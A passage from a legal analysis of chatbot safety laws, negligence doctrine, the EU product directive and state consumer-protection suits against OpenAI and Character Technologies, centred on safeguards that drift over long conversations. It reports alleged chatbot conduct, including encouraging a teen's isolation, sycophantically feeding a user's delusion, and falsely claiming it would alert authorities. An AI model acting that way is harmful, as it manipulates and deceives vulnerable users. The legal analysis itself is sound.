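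One clause almost mentions drift explicitly. For users aged 16 and 17, an operator may turn memory on by default only if it has "effective guardrails against the risk of degradation" of its child safety measures. The operator could, for example, stop memory from bringing back earlier talk about high-risk subjects, or limit long conversations. The wording resembles OpenAI's statement of August 2025. But the clause applies only to turning memory on by default for this age group, so it would not help a 14-year-old whose parent had turned memory on, or any adult.

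A draft of the bill went further and would have required operators to ensure that a companion chatbot did not pose an "unreasonable risk" of certain harms to minors, according to CalMatters' bill history (2026). Legislators removed this requirement, which was close to a general duty of care. OpenAI could cite the removal as evidence that the legislature did not want such a duty. The families have a good reply, because the enacted text, like SB 243, leaves all other legal duties in place.

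Operators must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and must reasonably mitigate the risks they find. The act does not require the assessment to include long conversations. Large operators must also pay for independent audits, the first by 2029, but those with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. Smaller companion apps may therefore avoid the audits for years.

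Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can also sue over breaches of the rules on crisis response, default settings and the chatbot's behaviour, but not over a poor risk assessment. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress, and there is no $1,000 minimum.

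If an operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. That will help families, who otherwise depend on whatever the company chose to store. But the duty covers only conversations that indicate self-harm or a risk of it. To prove that the chatbot's behaviour changed, a family would also need the harmless early conversations, which the operator might have deleted.

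Lecher wrote that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. If the threat is credible and imminent, the act lets an operator connect the child directly to a crisis line instead.

### The laws in other states

New York acted first, requiring a crisis protocol and a recurring notice that the user is not talking to a human. In March 2026, Washington and Oregon followed California but added rules on how a chatbot may hold a minor's attention. Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, describes these rules as more robust than anything in California's SB 243.

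| Law | What triggers the duty | Main duty | Who enforces it | Remedy | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, General Business Law Article 47 | Time; suicidal or self-harm messages | "Not human" notice at the start and every three hours; crisis referral | Attorney general | Civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day | 5 November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Suicidal messages; time, for known minors | Suicide protocol; break reminder every three hours for minors | Injured people | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater; injunction | 1 January 2026 |
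| Washington, HB 2225 | Suicidal messages; time; manipulative behaviour towards minors | Crisis protocol; notices every three hours, or hourly for minors; measures against manipulation | Attorney general; injured people | Injunction; actual damages, which a court may increase | 1 January 2027 |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Suicidal messages, especially repeated ones; engagement techniques used on minors | Crisis referral, then further intervention; limits on those techniques | Injured people | $1,000 per violation | 1 January 2027 |
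| California, Adam's Law | A child's use; time; threats of self-harm; the chatbot's replies | Time limits; crisis protocol; measures against listed behaviours | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents | Civil penalties; actual damages; injunction | Mostly 1 July 2027 |

The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts that a user expresses, but it doesn't mention the chatbot's own words. The law covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship, so OpenAI could dispute whether it applies to ChatGPT.

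Oregon's law is better suited to conversations that keep getting worse. Tobey and colleagues note that the operator must provide "additional intervention", based on clinical best practice, when a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. Colorado and Georgia also require escalation for repeated or severe signs of crisis. These requirements all depend on the user saying something alarming.

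Washington's HB 2225 offers a limited remedy to people harmed by a chatbot. Mondaq, a legal news service, lists injunctions, actual damages and an increase of up to three times those damages, capped at $25,000. But HB 2225 works through the state's Consumer Protection Act, which compensates people for injury to their "business or property", and the Washington Supreme Court held in *Ambach v. French* (2009) that this excludes damages for personal injury. A bereaved family might recover subscription fees under HB 2225 but would need negligence or product law to recover anything else. In Oregon, a plaintiff can claim $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

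Connecticut's 2026 law, which takes effect in 2027, bans a kind of product instead of prescribing a procedure. According to Tobey and colleagues, nobody may offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. They add that Connecticut lists more of these interactions than the other states do.

Evidence of drift could be decisive under that wording. A chatbot that behaves well in every short test is still capable of a harmful reply if it produces one after six hours. OpenAI has acknowledged that long conversations can weaken safeguards. But read literally, the ban might cover every chatbot built on a language model, since no developer can show that its model is incapable of a harmful reply. Newsom vetoed a similarly structured California bill, AB 1064, in October 2025 because he feared it could keep minors from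 using these products altogether. Connecticut's courts may avoid such a broad ban by reading "reasonably foreseeable" to mean a realistic risk rather than a bare possibility.

Companies complain that fifty states could produce fifty versions of these rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* expects that many operators will have to comply with the California, Oregon and Washington laws at the same time. The legal cost will be harder on small companies than on OpenAI. But most of the differences are a matter of degree. An operator that sends minors a notice every hour and suggests a break can satisfy both Washington's timing rule and a three-hour rule. The conflict between Connecticut and the other states is harder to resolve, because a stricter timer isn't enough and an operator may have to keep minors off the product in Connecticut.

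### A four-hour session

A hypothetical case shows how differently these laws work. A 15-year-old girl who gave her real age when she signed up talks to a companion chatbot for four hours. She never mentions suicide or self-harm. For the first two hours they discuss homework and a television series. In the third hour she complains about her friends, and the chatbot starts to agree that they don't deserve her. By the fourth it is suggesting that she skip a party, hide her feelings from her mother and talk to it instead.

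| Law | Duty triggered by her words | Duty triggered by time | Duty triggered by the chatbot's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | None | "Not human" notice at the start and after three hours | None |
| California, until 31 December 2026 | None | Break reminder after three hours | None |
| California, January to June 2027 | None | None | None |
| California, from July 2027 | None | By default, a stop after one hour and a limit of two hours a day | Reasonable measures against encouraging emotional reliance or secrecy about safety concerns |
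| Washington, from January 2027 | None | "Not human" notice every hour | Reasonable measures against manipulative engagement |
| Oregon, from January 2027 | None | A periodic reminder | Limits on manipulative engagement, which probably apply |
| Connecticut, from 2027 | None | None that would end the session | A ban on offering the chatbot to her, if a listed harm was foreseeable |

The crisis protocols, which all twelve states require, do not help her because they depend on words she never uses. Under SB 243 she gets one reminder, an hour before the session ends, and an operator that sends it has complied even if the chatbot's next message tells her to stay home.

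The default time limits in Adam's Law would stop this conversation before its third hour, without anyone having to judge its content. They would also stop a girl who was spending her Saturday writing a novel with the chatbot. A parent who thinks of the chatbot as a homework tool may well lift the limits.

In that case the operator must rely on measures against particular behaviours. Telling her to bring her troubles to the chatbot would encourage emotional reliance, which Adam's Law covers. Hiding her feelings from her mother might count as not sharing a health concern. Advice to skip a party doesn't clearly match anything on the list, although it may isolate her the most.

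Washington's law fits the session better. According to the law firm Hunton, it imposes a duty to take reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques that start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. The Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* lists output designed to promote isolation from family or friends as one of these techniques. If the behaviour resulted from drift, however, the operator could argue that nobody designed the output to do that. The girl's lawyers would answer that the duty is to take reasonable measures, and that a company which never tested a four-hour conversation took none. That seems the better reading, since otherwise an operator could escape liability by knowing less about its own chatbot.

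These examples suggest that legislatures have found it easiest to regulate what an operator can readily detect. Software can count hours of use and recognise many suicidal messages. It is less able to tell sympathy from encouragement to withdraw from other people, and a rule based on that difference leaves judges nearly as much to decide as negligence law does.

### What a violation or compliance means in a negligence suit

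Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a statute can matter in a case even if the plaintiff does not sue under it. In California, section 669 of the Evidence Code lets a court presume that a defendant was careless if the plaintiff shows that:

- the defendant violated a statute or regulation
- the violation caused the death or injury
- the injury was of a kind that the rule was meant to prevent
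- the injured person belonged to the group that the rule was meant to protect

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a careful person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

Suppose an operator had no crisis protocol, and a user died after writing about suicide and receiving no referral. The legislature meant to prevent this injury and protect this kind of user, so the dispute would be about causation. A missed three-hour reminder in the Saturday session is a much weaker basis for a claim, because the plaintiff would have to show that the girl would have stopped talking if she had seen it.

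California courts generally treat section 669 as a way to prove a breach of duty, and they still require the duty itself to come from another source. OpenAI could therefore accept that it broke a chatbot statute and still argue that it owed no duty of care in negligence. The families would rely on section 1714 to establish that duty, and they could also sue separately under the chatbot statute.

Other states give violations different weight. In New York, breaking a state law that imposes a specific duty usually counts as negligence in itself. In Washington, a jury may generally treat a violation only as evidence of negligence.

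Complying with a statute is rarely a complete defence. Section 16 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts on physical and emotional harm provides that an actor who obeys a statute may still be negligent, because legislatures often set minimums. For example, a driver who stays under the speed limit can still be driving too fast in fog. By the same logic, an operator that sends every required reminder can still be negligent if it knows that its chatbot becomes manipulative between reminders.

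OpenAI's best authority for leaving the duty to legislatures is probably *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993). A mother who read only Spanish gave her baby aspirin, and the child developed Reye's syndrome, a serious illness that the English label warned about. The California Supreme Court refused to hold the manufacturer liable for omitting a Spanish warning, because lawmakers had considered which warnings must appear in other languages and required only English for this one. A chatbot operator could argue that the legislature has likewise considered how often a chatbot must interrupt a teenager, and that a jury shouldn't require more.

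The clauses in SB 243 and Adam's Law that preserve all other duties are a strong answer to this view. They suggest that legislators meant to add to negligence law, not to limit what courts could require. Legislators would be choosing such a limit if they adopted the Reason Foundation's defence for good-faith compliance.

### Bills in Congress and federal pre-emption

Congress could replace much of this with one national rule, but it does not appear to have passed a law on minors and chatbots. The House approved a children's online safety bill in June 2026, and Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that a competing Senate measure was an obstacle to its enactment. In August a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own on addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several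 senators had called the House bill "toothless".

In June, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which addresses emotional dependence as well as harmful content (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). In July, Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed parental safeguards and a ban on chatbots encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would bear more directly on the lawsuits because it would treat AI systems as products under a federal liability law. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will have to be reintroduced.

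The most ambitious plan would set a general duty of care. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose this duty on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Under the doctrine of pre-emption, a valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it or that Congress chose to replace.

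Whether families could still sue for negligence under a federal statute would depend largely on its wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute overriding state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked negligence claims. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it held that a statute overriding a state "law or regulation" on boat safety did not block such claims. If Congress overrode both state statutes and negligence law without giving injured people a right to sue, the result could be a federal duty that only the government could enforce.

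The president has less power to do this alone. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous ones. The law firm Nelson Mullins points out that the order lacks the pre-emptive force of an Act of Congress. The order also directed officials to exempt child safety laws from the pre-emption they proposed to Congress. That exemption would protect much of Adam's Law, but perhaps not the clauses on suicidal adults.

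### Challenges in court

No company seems to have sued to block a chatbot statute yet. The nearest comparison is a lawsuit that NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, filed against New York on 13 November 2026 over a law that requires social media platforms to display mental health warnings. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, argues for the group that the state is forcing websites to speak for it. A court has already blocked a similar law in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

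Judges sometimes side with states that pass such laws. In June 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for Ohio over its restrictions on minors' use of social media. Mike Masnick (2026) criticised the decision on the blog Techdirt as a victory for moral panic.

The notices in chatbot statutes are probably easier to defend than New York's social media warnings. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court has given governments more freedom to require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about their services. A notice that the chatbot is not human states such a fact, but it is less clear that advice to take a break does.

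Rules about what the chatbot may write face the general First Amendment defence more directly, because a regulator must read a reply to decide whether its praise was excessive. A timer is easier to defend in court but would have done little about the chatbot's behaviour in the Saturday session. A ban on encouraging isolation addresses that behaviour but gives a company more grounds to challenge the law. States can improve their chances of defending such rules by limiting them to children and to a short list of harmful acts, as Washington has partly done.

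### The European alternative

The European Union relies on a broad rule about defective products. Directive 2024/2853, which replaces a law from 1985, applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, and its preamble extends this to AI systems used over the internet. European courts will therefore not need to decide, as Schulman must, whether a chatbot is a product or a service.

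As under American strict liability, an injured person must show a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but not carelessness. Damage includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health", so a diagnosed psychosis would qualify even without bodily injury, but distress that no doctor would recognise as a medical condition would not. The girl in the Saturday session would probably have no claim after one bad evening, but might have one if months of such conversations left her with depression.

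A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the people the product is for, and the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. They must also consider the time during which the manufacturer still controls the product. This last factor counts against OpenAI because it never gives up control of ChatGPT.

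The directive also makes defects and causation easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causation if the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. In most countries it can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. After OpenAI's public statements about long conversations, that defence looks weak for any company whose chatbot has the same fault.

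Chatbot companies will still argue that their chatbots' replies are information, which the new directive's preamble says is not a product. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), a reader followed a newspaper's health tip, which told her to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours when the author had meant minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A claimant can respond that the newspaper only carried the advice, whereas a chatbot's software produces its replies, and that the defect lies in safeguards that stopped working. No court has yet applied the new directive to that question.

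Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, where the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The distortion can be the system's "objective" or its "effect", so if a chatbot drifts into isolating a teenager, a regulator need not prove that anyone at the company wanted it to. The regulator would still have to show that the chatbot exploited the teenager's age and that significant harm was reasonably likely.

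The ban does not cover all vulnerable users. Loneliness and recent bereavement are not among the listed grounds, and a suicidal adult may be covered only if their condition counts as a disability. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act does not give victims a right to damages, so they would have to sue under national law or the product directive. Under the directive, a court must presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the same kind of injury. A European family would have to establish early in its case that Article 5 is such a requirement.

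## The use of consumer protection law against chatbot companies

In 2026, American state attorneys general began bringing claims against Character Technologies and OpenAI under existing state laws on unfair or deceptive business practices. These claims concern what a company told the public about its chatbot's safety and how it profited from people who came to depend on the chatbot. The state doesn't have to show that a chatbot is a product or that the company owed a particular user a duty of care.

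### Deception and unfairness

Most of the state laws resemble section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces. The FTC's 1983 policy statement defines deception as a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A practice can be deceptive even if the company did not intend to mislead anyone.

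Suppose a company tells parents that its chatbot won't give information about suicide methods, but its own tests show that the chatbot refuses 99 in 100 such requests at the start of a conversation and only 80 in 100 after three hundred messages. A parent who tries the chatbot for ten minutes will find the claim accurate, but it is misleading about how the chatbot behaves in a long conversation with their child. To prove deception, a state would need the company's claim, the test results and some reason to think the claim mattered to parents. It would not have to prove that a child was hurt or that any particular parent had relied on the claim.

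A practice can be unfair even if the company makes no misleading claim. Under the federal test, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A state could apply this test to a company that builds a chatbot to prolong conversations and then sells subscriptions to the people who cannot stop. The state would have to show that substantial injury occurred or was likely, but it could add up small harms to many people.

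Companies will dispute each part of this test. The FTC's 1980 policy statement treats risks to health as substantial injury but says emotional harm ordinarily isn't enough, so a case based on loneliness would be harder to win than one based on self-harm. A company can also argue that users can avoid the injury by closing the app. The state has a good reply in cases of drift, because users can't easily avoid a danger that appears only after weeks of good behaviour have won their trust. Weighing the benefits raises the same difficulty as the risk-benefit test in product law.

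A deception claim also avoids much of the argument about free speech. An advertisement is the company's own commercial speech, and since *Central Hudson* (1980) the Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. Section 230 gives the company little protection either, because the company wrote the advertisement itself. An unfairness claim has less of this advantage, because the state is objecting to a practice within the conversation itself.

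Both American and European law can take account of vulnerable users. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, such as teenagers, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a similar rule for people who are vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, if the trader could foresee the effect on them.

### Actions against companion apps

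In January 2025 the FTC referred a complaint about My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, to the Justice Department. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, objected partly on First Amendment grounds. The referral was the FTC's first step against a chatbot aimed at young people, and it did not lead to a public case.

In September 2025, the FTC, then chaired by Ferguson, ordered seven companies to explain how their chatbots affect children. The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how each company makes money from engagement, how it tests for harm before and after release, and what it tells users and parents about the risks. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The answers could show whether companies test long conversations, but the FTC does not appear to have published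 findings yet.

Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, the same week the company announced its settlement with Megan Garcia. The state accused the company of presenting Character.AI as safe while exposing children to sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* described the complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer protection and privacy laws. A private settlement with one family doesn't prevent a state from suing over the same app.

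Character Technologies had already stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. This removed the setting in which a chatbot's behaviour is most likely to worsen, at least for those the company correctly identified as minors. No court had ordered the change, but the company was facing private lawsuits and official inquiries.

In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company that makes the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app had no real age check and could give children unsuitable replies. In April 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had not identified a valid legal basis for using people's data, had given users an inadequate privacy notice, and had no means of keeping children out, although it said the app was not for children.

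The Italian authority fined Luka for how it handled data, so the fine does little to establish whether an operator must keep a chatbot's behaviour stable. But under data protection law, the authority could act within days of examining the app and order Luka to stop without proving that a user had come to harm.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida's *Complaint* of June 2026 contains ten counts, four of them under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. That act covers "any good or service", tangible or intangible, so the consumer protection counts do not depend on whether ChatGPT is a product. Florida argues that people who use the free version are also consumers, because they provide their data in exchange for access.

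Florida disputes several of OpenAI's safety claims. OpenAI has said that safety is "core to our mission" and advertised that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default." Florida responds that the free version doesn't check ages, and that parents receive alerts only in limited situations and only if they have linked their account to their child's. It also accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming that ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety. According to the complaint, the company evaluated GPT-4o for one week instead of the months it needed, so it could launch a day before a rival product from Google.

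Some of these claims are easier to attack than others. Courts usually treat vague boasts as puffery, which no reasonable buyer takes literally, and a statement about a company's mission may count as puffery too. A statement that teenagers are kept safe by default is closer to a factual claim, although OpenAI can point out that it wrote "helps keep" and not "keeps". The claim about testing is the easiest to check, because records will show what the company tested and for how long.

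#### What Florida alleges about long conversations

Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to draw users into "deeper and deeper conversations" by agreeing with them, imitating empathy and remembering personal details. The state cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". It alleges that OpenAI gains training data and subscriptions from the extra use.

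The case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian, illustrates the unfairness theory. Florida alleges that over several weeks ChatGPT convinced Brooks that his amateur mathematics had broken modern cryptography. It allegedly told him that he needed a paid subscription to develop his theory, and he bought one immediately. If this is true, OpenAI made money directly from a delusion its product was feeding. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later examined the conversations and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. These percentages are averages, so they don't show whether the flattery grew over time or was there from the start.

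Florida does not allege that ChatGPT's safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, and it doesn't cite OpenAI's August 2025 statement that they do. This seems a missed opportunity, because a state could argue that a company misleads parents when it advertises safety by default without mentioning a weakness it has acknowledged. OpenAI would reply that it disclosed the problem publicly and has since reduced it. The first point is not very strong, because the FTC expects a company to put an important qualification where people who see the claim will notice it. The second would matter more if OpenAI could show that its safeguards now work throughout the conversations that teenagers actually have.

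#### False statements by the chatbot itself

Florida also treats some of ChatGPT's own words as deception. It says the chatbot's use of "I" and emotional language falsely implies human characteristics. Its more troubling example is Joshua Enneking, who died by suicide in 2025. ChatGPT allegedly told him that it would alert the authorities if he described specific and imminent plans, but did not do so. If that happened, ChatGPT gave a user in danger a false description of a safeguard.

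Under this theory, drift could be a form of deception. A chatbot might describe itself accurately in its fifth message but claim in its five-hundredth that it is conscious or has called for help. A court would have to decide whether a sentence that nobody at the company wrote or approved counts as the company's statement. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible when its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. American courts have not settled the question for conversations like Enneking's. A claim based on the chatbot's replies would also face the First Amendment defence that a claim about advertising avoids.

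Florida's other six counts include negligence and strict product liability. For negligence, the state, like any other plaintiff, must prove that OpenAI owed a duty of care. It argues that OpenAI assumed this duty voluntarily as a condition of selling ChatGPT in Florida, which is a weak form of the negligent undertaking argument.

### The suits of October 2026 and after

On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan attacks. This is closer to a theory of drift than Florida's, because the harm comes after the user has learned to rely on the chatbot. But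 a chatbot can exploit trust without changing its behaviour, if the user starts asking about more dangerous subjects.

The states rely on general consumer protection statutes, with some local additions. Nebraska, for example, is suing under two laws on deceptive and unfair trade and the Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works. Some also ask for limits on self-improving AI models, though this demand has little to do with chatbot conversations.

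OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that "no system can be perfect". In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter safeguards. It also said that state policies should apply to the whole industry, not to one company. The argument that no system can be perfect is a reasonable defence to negligence, but it is less useful against a deception claim if the company's advertising made the protections sound more reliable to parents.

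Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman later in October, also under consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Concern about chatbots is bipartisan, although all but one of the eight earlier states have Republican attorneys general. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general from both parties wrote to OpenAI, Meta, Luka and other companies about sexual conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). In a second letter that December, attorneys general demanded better safeguards for vulnerable users generally. These letters will make it harder for the companies to deny that they knew of such risks, although neither establishes that they knew about drift.

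California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, first tried persuasion, and in September 2025 he said he was "encouraged" after talking to OpenAI's Sam Altman about the Raine case (Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025)). By June 2026 California and New York were leading a multistate investigation of OpenAI. New York's subpoena covered user engagement and retention, the treatment of minors and older people, and the internal policies governing the company's models (ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*). Bonta sued OpenAI in November over what it says about developing AI safely, not over its chatbot's conversations (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)).

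State attorneys general's power to investigate may be as valuable as their lawsuits. They can demand internal documents before filing a complaint, whereas a family usually has to sue and wait for a judge to let the case proceed. If subpoenas produce tests of long conversations that later become public, families could use them to show what OpenAI knew.

The states also have a recent success to copy. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. The settlement shows how much pressure states can apply, but not whether their legal theory works for chatbots.

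### Private claims and unlicensed therapy

Consumers can often sue under these laws too, but a bereaved family gains less from them than a state does. Florida's act excludes claims for personal injury or death, so Sewell Setzer's mother could have used the deceptive-practices claim that survived in *Garcia* to recover money spent on the app, but not damages for his death. She had alleged that some characters insisted they were real people and that others passed as licensed therapists.

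California's Unfair Competition Law is similarly limited. It forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, but a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, and can obtain only restitution and an injunction. The Raines say that their son paid for a ChatGPT subscription. They could recover those fees, but the amount would be very small compared with their wrongful death claim. This part of their suit is important because an injunction could change how ChatGPT treats other users.

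The word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff base a claim on a violation of almost any other law. The Raines base theirs on California's ban on practising psychology without a licence. They allege that ChatGPT used open-ended questions and clinical empathy to change Adam's feelings and behaviour, and that this amounted to psychotherapy.

The claim has some appeal when a chatbot's behaviour has drifted. A student who opens ChatGPT for help with geometry hasn't hired a therapist, but after months of nightly conversations about despair, those conversations may look much like therapy. The licensing rules also help the family with a problem in their negligence claim. In *Nally*, the California Supreme Court noted that the legislature had exempted clergy from the licensing rules, and treated this as a reason not to impose a therapist's duties on a pastor. Software companies have no similar exemption.

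However, the statute defines psychotherapy as the use of psychological methods "in a professional relationship". OpenAI can argue that it never offered such a relationship, and that a sympathetic friend who asks open-ended questions is not breaking the law. A broad reading could make it unlawful for a chatbot to comfort anyone. The claim would be stronger against an operator that presents a character as a psychologist, because the user has some reason to believe the relationship is professional.

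Some state legislatures have started to regulate AI health advice and therapy more directly. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI systems from suggesting, in their advertising or functionality, that a licensed health professional is providing the advice. An Illinois law passed in August 2025 goes further and bans companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. It applies to services offered as therapy, so it may not cover a general-purpose chatbot that gradually starts acting as a therapist.

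A regulator can also avoid the question of what counts as professional practice by challenging the company's claims. The FTC did this with DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like a human lawyer. An FTC order finalized in 2025 required the company to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. The same approach would work against a mental health chatbot whose maker had tested only its first few replies.

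### Whether a company could comply by promising less

A company that loses a deception case can change its advertising without changing its chatbot. OpenAI could stop mentioning teenagers' safety and add a notice that safeguards may weaken in long conversations. Florida asks the court to forbid OpenAI to "misrepresent or fail to warn of" ChatGPT's risks, and a warning might satisfy that part of the order. Parents would be better informed, but the chatbot would still respond to a suicidal adult in the same way.

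Disclosing that a chatbot's protections fade in long conversations has drawbacks as a way for a company to avoid deception claims. OpenAI wants parents and schools to trust ChatGPT, and a prominent admission of this kind would drive customers away. Regulators also look at the overall impression an advertisement gives, so a disclaimer in small print may not stop it from being misleading. The company could still face an unfairness claim if the warning doesn't help people avoid the injury. A 14-year-old who regards the chatbot as a friend will probably ignore a notice about long conversations.

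Other laws can require a company to make claims that regulators can then test. California's SB 243, for example, requires operators to publish their crisis protocols. If a published protocol fails in long conversations and the operator doesn't disclose that limit, the attorney general could call the publication deceptive. The disclosure rule sets no standard for long conversations, but the attorney general could still hold operators to what they publish.

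Penalties can be large, but they normally go to the state, and the relatives of someone who died would not automatically receive any of the money. Florida's maximum is $10,000 for each wilful violation, so a court that counted 10,000 violations could impose $100 million. A violation can be "wilful" even if the company merely should have known that its conduct was deceptive. The FTC has less financial power, since it generally cannot obtain penalties for a company's first breach of section 5. Consumer protection law may deter companies, but families still need negligence or product law for compensation.

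### What injunctions and settlements can require

Settlements with other technology companies show that regulators can obtain more than a change of wording. Three are particularly relevant to chatbots:

| Company and date | What the regulator alleged | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Epic Games, 2022 (FTC) | *Fortnite* unfairly exposed children and teenagers to strangers by switching on voice and text chat by default | Chat off by default for children and teenagers; $275 million penalty for breaking children's privacy rules |
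| NGL Labs, 2024 (FTC and Los Angeles prosecutors) | An anonymous messaging app falsely claimed that AI filtered out bullying | No users under 18; $5 million |
| Pieces Technologies, 2024 (Texas) | A medical AI company gave hospitals misleading figures about how often its software made things up | Disclose how it calculates error rates, or have an independent auditor support its claims; disclose known harmful uses; no payment |

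The Epic settlement is the best precedent for making a company change a product's design. Regulators used the unfairness test to challenge a default setting, and the company had to reverse it. A similar settlement term could change a chatbot's default settings for teenagers, much as Adam's Law will in California. The NGL settlement shows that a company can lose all access to young users if it exaggerates what its safeguards do.

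The Pieces settlement is the most relevant to drift, although the company paid no penalty. Texas treated the stated failure rate of a language model as a factual claim that the company had to define and support. A state could ask the same of OpenAI, with separate failure rates for the first, fiftieth and five-hundredth messages. Publishing these figures would not oblige OpenAI to improve them, but it would let parents, journalists and competitors see how quickly the safeguards weakened.

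Judges have less freedom than negotiators in setting a company's obligations. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain a "reasonable" data security programme, because the order was too vague to enforce. An injunction requiring OpenAI to prevent drift would also be too vague. An order to run a defined set of three-hundred-message tests before each release, and to withhold any model that failed more often than a stated rate, would be much easier to enforce. The Raines have asked for something of this kind, including quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

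A detailed injunction about replies would still face a First Amendment challenge, but a company that agrees to the terms gives up that challenge in practice. OpenAI has accepted public supervision of its safety decisions before. When it restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that included a safety committee with the power to halt a model's release. They used their authority over charities rather than consumer protection law, but the states now suing could ask for a similar power tied to the results of long-conversation tests.

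## Whether developers can foresee and detect the change

Finding a developer negligent, or ordering it to test long conversations, makes sense only if developers who look for drift in a chatbot's behaviour can find it. A company is not careless for failing to prevent a change that nobody could have anticipated.

### What a company has to know, and when

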